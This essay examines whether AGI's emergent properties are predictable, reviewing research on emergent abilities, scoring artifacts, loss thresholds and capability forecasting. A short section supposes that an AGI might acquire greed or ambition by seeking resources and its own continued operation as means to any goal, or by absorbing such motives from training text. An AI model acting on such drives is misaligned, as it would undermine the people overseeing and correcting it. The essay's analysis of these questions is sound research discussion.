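# Whether the emergent properties of artificial general intelligence can be predicted, and which human traits intelligence alone would not produce

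## What emergence means and what the question is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Intelligence here means the ability to acquire knowledge and use it to reach goals, whatever the goals are. People often make two claims about AGI. One is that nobody can know its emergent properties in advance, because they appear only once a system is large or complex enough. The other is that AGI would not be greedy, hungry or ambitious, because those traits are human and intelligence alone does not produce them. But someone who thinks that nobody can foresee any of AGI's emergent properties cannot rule out that greed will be one of them.

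G. H. Lewes coined the word "emergence" in *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875), according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, and scientists and philosophers have since used it in several ways. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, defines it by novelty: a property of a whole is emergent if the individual parts do not have it. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, though a single gold atom is not. Mass is not emergent, because the mass of the whole is just the sum of the masses of the parts. Many writers also include unpredictability or sudden onset in the definition, but McKenzie argues that nobody has shown either to be necessary or sufficient for novelty. Water's density drops abruptly when it boils, yet liquid and gas differ only in degree, and some materials acquire new properties with no abrupt change at all. "Emergent"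 therefore does not mean "unpredictable", although people who make the claim about AGI often use it that way.

### Emergence in physics and philosophy

The slogan "more is different" comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct everything else from them. One of his examples is a series of molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The nitrogen passes through the base by quantum tunnelling, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and the sugar that living things make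 always spirals in the same direction and never flips. The same laws govern all these molecules and favour neither left nor right, but a chemist who works on sugar has to treat its handedness as a fixed fact, which would make no sense for ammonia.

Philosophers ask whether a new property follows from the parts at all. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when nobody could deduce truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain could not work out what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically coherent. Both arguments are controversial.

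Weak emergence is more modest and far more common. A weakly emergent property follows from the system's parts, but in practice people can find it only by running or observing the system. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the idea precisely for a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next and a set of starting conditions. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the starting conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and looking at the result.

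Bedau's example is mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Under this rule, a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino keeps changing, spreads, and throws off smaller patterns that travel away across the grid. Nobody knows how to tell from the rule alone whether it will grow for ever. People who ran it found that it settles down after 1,103 steps, inside an area of 51 by 109 cells. Even an ideal calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, so Bedau's point does not depend on human slowness.

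This account has two weak spots. Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate lacks a shorter derivation, so the case rests on nobody having found one. And Wilson (2013), as reported in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that a definition based on what we can derive describes our knowledge, not the world. That objection has little force against Chalmers, who defines weak emergence by what is unexpected and calls emergence a psychological property. The dispute makes little practical difference to a forecaster, because if no shortcut is available, for whatever reason, the only way to find out what the system will do is to run it.

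Like the Game of Life's, the behaviour of an AI system on a computer is weakly emergent at most, because each output follows from the numbers in the program, the input and any random draws. Whether such a system could be conscious is a separate question, and greed or ambition, as patterns of behaviour, do not depend on the answer.

### Emergence in machine learning

Researchers who study large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, use the word more narrowly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) traces this usage to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. Under that paper's definition, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is a standard example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable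 numbers inside the network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The last model is more than thirteen times the size of the one before it, and researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are.

Krakauer and colleagues also found studies that use the term more loosely than the definition suggests, calling an ability such as reasoning by analogy emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Chalmers had considered a similar idea long before, that a system has an emergent property when something interesting arises in it that was not part of the designer's goals. He borrowed the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer system that overloads when around 35 people are using it, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design.

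Krakauer and colleagues think that most of this has little to do with emergence in the scientific sense. They would reserve the word for cases where a network has formed a new, simpler internal description of its task that can explain its behaviour without reference to every parameter. Test scores alone, they point out, cannot establish this. They also distinguish two ways complex structure arises. In a crystal, order arises from simple parts interacting in simple ways. A language model, like a brain or an economy, takes in a great deal of structure from a complex environment, which for the model is a vast body of text. The distinction applies to traits as much as to abilities, because a trait that appears in a large model may have come from the text and not from the model's size.

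### Three meanings of unpredictable

Something is unpredictable in principle when no amount of knowledge and calculation would yield the answer beforehand. Strongly emergent properties would be unpredictable in this sense. Mathematics sets a different kind of limit. A general-purpose computer can be built out of patterns in the Game of Life, and Bedau concludes from this that no single procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever stabilise. This limit applies only to methods meant to cover all cases, so many particular predictions are still possible. For example, anyone can check in a minute that a square block of four living cells will never change.

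A property that is "unpredicted so far" may still be predictable. Anderson recalls that physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, for 30 years before they explained it. McKenzie lists many other states of matter that experimenters discovered and theorists had not predicted, despite knowing the laws. Theorists did predict topological insulators, materials that conduct on their surface but not in their interior, and a handful of other states. Each time, they worked from a simplified model of the relevant behaviour rather than a full microscopic description of a particular substance. So a property that one method cannot predict may be predictable by another. This applies to emergent abilities in machine learning too, because their definition mentions only one method of prediction, extrapolation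 from smaller models.

Other outcomes can be predicted across many cases but not in a single case. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that moves diagonally across the Game of Life grid. An observer usually has to run a random starting field to find out whether it will soon produce a glider. Bedau shows one field in which a glider is forming by step 26 and another that has produced none by step 115. Yet someone who runs many random fields will find that most of them produce gliders quickly, and can measure the proportion accurately enough to state it as a law. Forecasts of this type require counting many similar cases, so anyone who wants to make one about AGI has to decide which existing systems are similar enough.

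The claim that nobody can know AGI's emergent properties in advance could mean any of these things, and support for one meaning is not support for the others. For instance, a long list of past surprises is good evidence that forecasters have done badly, but it is no evidence that prediction is impossible in principle. It is also possible to know a system's general tendencies while being uncertain about the details of its behaviour.

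### Capability, propensity and drive

What someone is trying to predict also matters. A capability is what a system can do when it tries. A propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. A drive is a standing motive, such as hunger, that influences behaviour across many situations.

Lying shows the difference between being able to do something, tending to do it, and wanting to do it. Nearly every adult can lie, which takes some imagination and a rough idea of what the listener believes. Some people tend to lie, at least when the truth is embarrassing, such as by blaming the traffic whenever they are late. Fewer people want to deceive, and they look for chances to mislead anyone, even when honesty would serve them just as well.

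The ability to deceive, the tendency to deceive and the wish to deceive each require different evidence. One successful lie proves the ability. To establish a tendency, an observer has to count how often the person lies over many occasions when they could have told the truth. A wish to deceive is harder to establish, because the observer has to see the pattern persist as the setting and the rewards change. An absence of lies also has different implications for each, since a person who has never lied may still be able to.

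Intelligence, as defined above, is a capability, as is three-digit addition, whereas greed, hunger and ambition are drives. Evidence that models gain abilities as they grow therefore does not show whether they also gain motives. Similarly, being able to predict a system's test scores would not by itself make it possible to predict what the system will tend to do with its abilities.

### How developers train a model

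A large language model begins as a neural network with random parameter values. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm compares them with the actual next tokens and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, the measure of prediction error. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. The later stages, called post-training, shape it into an assistant, or into an agent that uses software to carry out tasks over many steps. Developers usually train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and each attempt is scored by human raters, another model or an automatic check.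 The algorithm then changes the parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the text, the examples and the scoring, but they do not write the finished behaviour into the network by hand, and they test the model to find out what it has learned.

### Where a trait could come from

If an AGI turned out to be greedy or ambitious, the trait could have several causes. It might appear with scale alone, as some abilities seem to. In people, appetites, status-seeking and the fear of scarcity have a biological and cultural history, which raises the question of whether intelligence helped produce them or merely arose in the same species. Pursuing a goal might be enough to produce such traits in an AGI, since resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. A model might also absorb human motives from text that people wrote, or training by reward might strengthen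 motives that happened to go with high scores. Finally, traits that help AI systems multiply can become common through selection, without any developer choosing them, when people copy some systems and abandon others or when systems spread by their own success.

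## Why abilities can appear suddenly as models grow

As developers give a language model more parameters, data and computing power, its loss falls smoothly. Researchers describe the fall with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss to the size of the model or of its training run. But scores on some tasks stay at the level of guessing through several model sizes and then climb steeply. If abilities can appear this suddenly, a motive might too, so it matters what the jumps are and what causes them.

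### The original evidence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered published results for five families of models: GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. They plotted each family's scores against the computing power used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, and looked for scores that stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. The models received few-shot prompts, which give a few solved examples before a new question, and had no further training on the task.

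Eight tasks showed this pattern. On short sums, like the three-digit additions above, GPT-3's score rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations and 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA's at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. Other tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects. Models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better on MMLU than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

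On one test, a sudden improvement overturned an explanation for earlier models' failure. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored at chance. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But PaLM rose above chance without such a change when it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

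Some techniques also helped only large models. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers to maths problems only at around 100 billion parameters. Training on tasks phrased as instructions lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but improved it at around 100 billion. However, other researchers soon got similar instruction-following from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM also beat chance on 14 tasks that much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed, possibly because of better training data. So the same ability can appear at different model sizes.

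Almost all of these tests measure capability, but Wei and colleagues also reviewed a few findings about models' tendencies. Larger models could produce more toxic text in response to certain prompts, though including examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour in the prompt reduced this. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods on one test, but the largest Gopher model did far better than chance on a multiple-choice version of it. These findings show tendencies to write certain kinds of text and are not evidence of a drive.

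### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, for example as loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The model's probability of getting a token right is p = e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a correct answer has L tokens, and that the scorer gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of earning the point is p^L.

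For an answer of five tokens, the numbers are:

| Probability that each token is right (p) | Probability that all five are right (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 adds about 3 percentage points to the all-or-nothing score, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 30, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds more than 40. The average number of wrong tokens, however, falls in proportion to the rise in p. Longer answers make the jump sharper. With 20 tokens, the score is about 0.01 when p is 0.8 and about 0.36 when p is 0.95.

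Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a p of 0.2 gets about one in 3,000 five-token answers completely right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions. Wide gaps between model sizes also exaggerate it. In March 2023, outside researchers had access to GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and even a gradual improvement between the last two sizes would look like a single step.

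Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even when the answer is a single letter. The model gets a point only if it assigns the right option a higher probability than any other option, so that probability can rise for a long time before the score changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they required every digit to be right, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models sometimes got whole answers right, at a rate above chance.

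They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so this pattern suggests that the jumps depend partly on the scoring rule. For LaMDA, the jumps on the multiple-choice tasks they examined disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also created apparent jumps on purpose. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a fixed cutoff.

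The formula is an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because errors on different tokens are not independent. For example, a mistake in carrying a one can also make the next digit wrong. The measured scores still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

An answer often has to be fully correct to be useful. A payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit does not reach the right person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For someone who relies on the result, the jump from useless to useful is real, even if the model improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure may depend on what people want from the model.

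A smooth measure could still give warning of such a jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues had found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling as models grew, while their scores stayed flat. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would rise. To predict that from p, a forecaster would also need to know how many tokens have to be right and how errors cluster.

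Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the choice of scoring method explains only some reported emergent abilities. They could not test several of the models said to show such abilities, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, because the developers had kept them private. The dispute depends on whether any jumps remain when researchers use a smooth measure.

### A threshold in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some abilities that do appear suddenly. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and compared them by loss instead of size. They repeated the tests on the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, about every 43 billion tokens during training.

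Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the test sets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of maths word problems in English and in Chinese), all three models performed no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. After that, they improved gradually, without a sudden jump to mastery.

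Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they used smoother measures on the two exams. The probability that the model gave to the right option stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score, the measure that had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that is confident and wrong scores worse, and it can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. No model did better than 0.75 before the threshold. Smooth improvement on such a measure therefore does not always mean that an ability is growing.

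A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and N₀ and α are positive constants fitted to the data. If an ability begins when the loss falls below a value η, it begins at N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). More or better-suited training changes the loss that a model of a given size reaches, which explains why a smaller model can sometimes do what a larger one cannot.

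A different kind of task gives partial support. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports on models that had to resume or continue a sequence they had seen earlier in their input. Larger models learned to do this from fewer training examples, but models of different sizes generally began to succeed at about the same loss, except for the smallest model on one test. However, the abilities did not all share one threshold, since one appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and another at just over 0.1.

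These values cannot be compared with 2.2, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens. No one could have derived the figure of 2.2 beforehand. Du and colleagues suggest that the four test sets have a threshold because they are harder than the others, but they do not explain why the threshold is 2.2. They also warn that larger models may not show any new thresholds.

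### Separate skills and late generalisation

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) suggests that some real jumps occur because networks learn skills in discrete units, called quanta. As Schaeffer and colleagues describe the idea, predicting text may consist of many separate subtasks, and a larger network can learn more of them. The overall loss can still fall smoothly because it is an average over all the training text. Learning a skill that matters for only a small part of the text would barely change that average, even if performance on that part changed abruptly.

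The ability to do a task that requires several skills at once can appear suddenly. Suppose a task requires five skills, and a model of a given size has an independent 0.8 probability of having each one. The probability that it has all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The arithmetic is the same as in the scoring argument, but here the jump does not depend on strict scoring. A model that can read a word problem and choose the right operation but cannot multiply will not find the answer, even if the scoring is lenient.

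Some tasks may also require a network of a minimum size. Wei and colleagues point out that if a problem takes a certain number of steps, each depending on the one before, the network may need at least a proportional number of layers. Extra training would not help a network with fewer layers than that. They offer this as an intuition for some tasks, and say that there are few compelling explanations of why abilities emerge as they do.

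Jumps can also happen during training, in a network whose size never changes. A network can fit its training examples by memorising them, yet fail on new examples of the same kind. *Grokking* (Power et al., 2022) found that a network trained on a small set of algorithmic problems could go from chance to perfect performance on new problems well after it had fitted the training problems. Researchers now call this delayed improvement grokking. Anyone who tested such a network soon after it had fitted its training examples would have wrongly concluded that it could only memorise.

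It is less clear how much grokking explains about large language models. Grokking happens after a network has fitted its examples too closely, but large language models usually do not fit their whole training text closely. Du and colleagues suggest that grokking could still occur because the training text is a mixture, and a model may already have fitted some patterns in it, such as the addition of numbers, while it is still learning the rest. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

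### Training the same model many times

Most published scaling curves show one training run at each size, but chance can affect how a run turns out. Developers use a number called the random seed to randomize the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Summers and Dinneen (2021), cited in Havlík's *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that changing a single starting parameter by about one ten-billionth could affect the result as much as choosing all the starting parameters again.

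In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues examined how this affects sudden abilities. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each network size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes, some networks generalised well to the longer numbers, others failed, and few fell in between.

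This can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that 30% of runs succeed at one size, 45% at the next and 60% at the one after. The typical result switches from failure to success between the second size and the third, although the success rate rises by 15 percentage points each time. A researcher who trains one network at each size might see a jump at any of the three sizes, or see none. In the experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and the average score among them mostly rose gradually.

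The one abrupt change came at three layers, where some runs learned to handle the longer numbers. Networks with one or two layers never did, although those with one layer had perfect scores on numbers of the lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at a much larger size.

The idea of one threshold therefore combines the size at which success becomes possible with the size at which it becomes likely. Between those sizes, identical training plans can produce models with different abilities, so one run's success or failure does not show whether another model of the same size will have the ability.

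The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the largest loss on any token in the answer, so strict scoring did not produce them. This is evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, at least as a complete account. But Zhao and colleagues' results are also evidence against Wei and colleagues' description of an ability as absent below a certain scale and present above it.

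Training large language models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of the last layers with random values, and trained each model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each proportion of MMLU questions. When 5% of the data was MMLU questions, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% that guessing would give. Above 20%, all of them reached at least about the guessing level. The larger models did so consistently with only 10%.

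Much of this jump came from learning the multiple-choice format rather than from knowledge. The models near zero had not learned the format, and many of the others had learned it but were only guessing. The experiment also restarted only a small part of each network, so it may not reflect how much full training runs vary. Still, it shows that models can split into separate groups on an ability even when their training losses form a single smooth group, as they did across the 80 seeds. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that loss predicts performance, but their three main curves came from one model at each size, so they could not show how much repeated runs would differ.

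A third experiment tested which rule a model learned. The networks had to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar, which depends on sentence structure, and a simpler rule based on word order. Zhao and colleagues then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules give different answers. A network would score 100% if it followed the grammatical rule and 0% if it followed the word-order rule.

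With one mixture of training sentences, networks with three layers scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks were more consistent, but their size did not determine which rule they followed. Of all these results, this one bears most directly on traits, because it concerns what a model does when its training is compatible with two different behaviours. These were tiny networks learning artificial sentences, so the result cannot show how often a large model's tendencies vary between runs.

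### Whether a jump counts as emergence

Even a real jump may not be emergence in the scientific sense. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last piece, such as a final control loop, and then work perfectly. Its performance jumps, but nobody would call the result emergent. If training gradually builds something like a program inside a network, completing the last piece could cause the same kind of jump.

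They also doubt the common comparison with water freezing or boiling. Physicists can change one quantity, such as temperature, and watch the whole material reorganise. The "scale" on a graph of model performance stands for billions of interacting parameters, a vast and varied body of text, or both, even though it is plotted as one quantity.

Because test scores alone cannot establish emergence, Krakauer and colleagues would look inside the network. They list several signs, at least some of which should be present:

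- a new internal organisation that arises with scale and allows a simpler description
- a rapid transition to such an organisation
- compressed internal representations that the network uses to do its task better
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the use of what the network learned on one task to solve different ones

Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for emergence most persuasive when a change in performance accompanies a change inside the network. They accept one such case as an emergent capability. In unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image-processing network, the statistical pattern of the network's parameters changed form at the same point as a peak in its loss.

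A network trained on the board game Othello is a less certain case. It received only lists of legal moves, yet researchers found a representation of the board inside it. This would be emergence without any increase in scale. However, other researchers have argued that the representation is a large collection of separate rules of thumb. The evidence that the network relies on it to choose legal moves is also weak.

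Havlík argues, by contrast, that abilities in neural networks are genuinely emergent, and that disputes about scoring and loss thresholds miss the point. Each artificial neuron performs a simple operation, but an ability such as recognising a cat is spread across the network. In practice, nobody can work out what the network will do by examining its individual neurons.

That describes a trained network well, and it fits the broad definition of emergence as a property of the whole that the parts lack. But it applies to every learned ability, including those that improve smoothly and predictably, so it cannot explain why some appear suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues' stricter standard is more useful to forecasters because it gives them something to look for inside a network, in addition to its test scores. Researchers have found only a few cases that meet that standard, though, mostly in networks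 much simpler than a large language model.

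## How well new abilities have been forecast

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that a large language model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day. One of their examples was a series of Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved the given problem barely changed while the models grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% as they grew from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters. Researchers have since developed several ways to forecast abilities, and some researchers have forecast a model's abilities before it existed.

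### Forecasting the loss

To forecast a large model's loss, developers train a series of small models in the same way, fit a curve to their losses and extend it. The usual curve is

loss(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

where C is the computing power used in training, L∞, a and b are positive constants fitted to the small models, and L∞ is a floor, as in the earlier formula for model size. The part above the floor shrinks by the same proportion each time C grows tenfold. If b is 0.1, for example, ten times the computing power removes about a fifth of it.

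OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and used it to forecast GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI code that was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and reported that the forecast was highly accurate.

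Delphi is a series of openly available models trained with one recipe at many scales. Its developers registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance, using 1/300 of the computing power that model needed. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a description of the models on a hosting company's website.

### From loss to a test score

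Developers often forecast an ability in two steps. They forecast the larger model's loss from its computing power, then use existing models to estimate the score that goes with that loss. Suppose models with losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0 score 40%, 50% and 60% on a test, and the larger model's forecast loss is 1.8. A straight line through the three points gives a forecast score of 70%.

The second step fails if the existing models are all guessing. Three scores of 25% on a four-option test fit a curve that stays at 25% and a curve that is about to climb to 90% equally well. The relation between loss and score also depends on the training text. Du and colleagues' models performed about equally well at the same loss, but they had all learned from the same mixture of text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds to ability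 as long as the pretraining data stays the same. If a developer improves the data before training the large model, the relation measured on the small models may not hold.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second step works. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

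Small changes in method could also alter the result. When Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of training text, which one seemed better for conversational question-answering depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks and found different trends on three. On a test of common sense, one group's models improved steadily, while the trend for the other group's models changed direction.

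The 39% figure is the share of tasks in one set of experiments that fit a particular type of simple curve, not the chance that researchers can forecast any given ability. Some of the other tasks may follow an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning but easier once the rise has started. On one test of yes-or-no questions, one group missed a trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

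Later methods have done better on tasks where there is already some progress to extrapolate. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski et al. (2026) predicted accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those of their smaller experiments. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of using a fixed formula, to forecast a model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

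### Counting rare successes

OpenAI also forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, writing short programs in Python, on a set of problems called HumanEval. A model that usually fails a problem may still solve it once in a hundred attempts, and the share of attempts that succeed is its pass rate. OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems, the pass rate roughly followed

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

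where α and k are positive constants.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a similar formula from the scaling law for loss, using the same arithmetic as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scoring. The negative logarithm of the probability of a complete answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so if every token's loss falls towards zero at the same rate, the sum does too.

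This explains how a steep rise can be predictable. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power halves −log(pass rate) on some problem. As the value falls from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5, the pass rate rises from 2% to 14%, 37% and 61%. A test with one attempt per problem might miss the 2% pass rate, but a forecaster who measures it with many attempts can see the curve early.

OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and registered its forecasts before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It described the forecast for the third-easiest group as very accurate and most of the others as almost as good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method works only on problems that every small model can solve at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI therefore had no forecast for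 the hardest problems, where GPT-4 was most likely to show an ability that the small models lacked.

On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than by how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Using other tests as a guide

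A model's results on common tests can help forecast its results on less common ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a measure of general ability, alone accounted for nearly 80%.

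Within each family, these numbers rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Some families gained more ability than others from the same computing power, but Ruan and colleagues assumed that the step from general abilities to a new task was the same for all of them:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers, the β's and α are fitted constants, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Because one curve covers all families, the forecaster can fit it to dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family. With so many points, apparent jumps often turned out to be steep but continuous rises.

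Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones, including on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. They could often forecast where scores would rise sharply using only models that did slightly better than guessing. Forecasts based on computing power alone were much worse. They also used weaker models' scores to forecast GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks. They published their formulas in May 2024, and when they checked them about four months later against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, the forecasts remained accurate.

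This is good evidence that many abilities are less surprising than they first appeared. However, before a new model is trained, forecasters have to estimate its scores on common tests from the computing power and the record of the model's family, which adds another source of error. Comparisons between old and new models can also mislead. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training models on the tested tasks can make their scores look more predictable than they would otherwise be.

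### Abilities that the small models lack

Forecasting an ability is hardest when all existing models perform no better than chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that researchers can still get information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the more examples researchers use, the weaker the model can be.

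Snell and colleagues took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training and fine-tuned them on varying numbers of examples, D. They then estimated the pretraining loss E at which the ability began for each D, using the formula

E(D) = k(log D)^α + c

where k, α and c are fitted constants. By following the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, they could forecast the loss at which a larger model would gain the ability without any fine-tuning.

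Snell and colleagues checked their forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four tests, covering general knowledge, maths word problems, common sense and grammar, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. An error of that size can still correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast about difficult programming problems, they estimated that the LLaMA 2 models needed to reduce their loss by about 0.15, which meant growing from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. They could not check that forecast because Meta had not released a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

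They also repeated the test without the later saved versions, to see how early the method would have worked. For general knowledge and maths, it worked using models trained with about a quarter of the computing power at which the ability appeared. For common sense and grammar, it needed about half.

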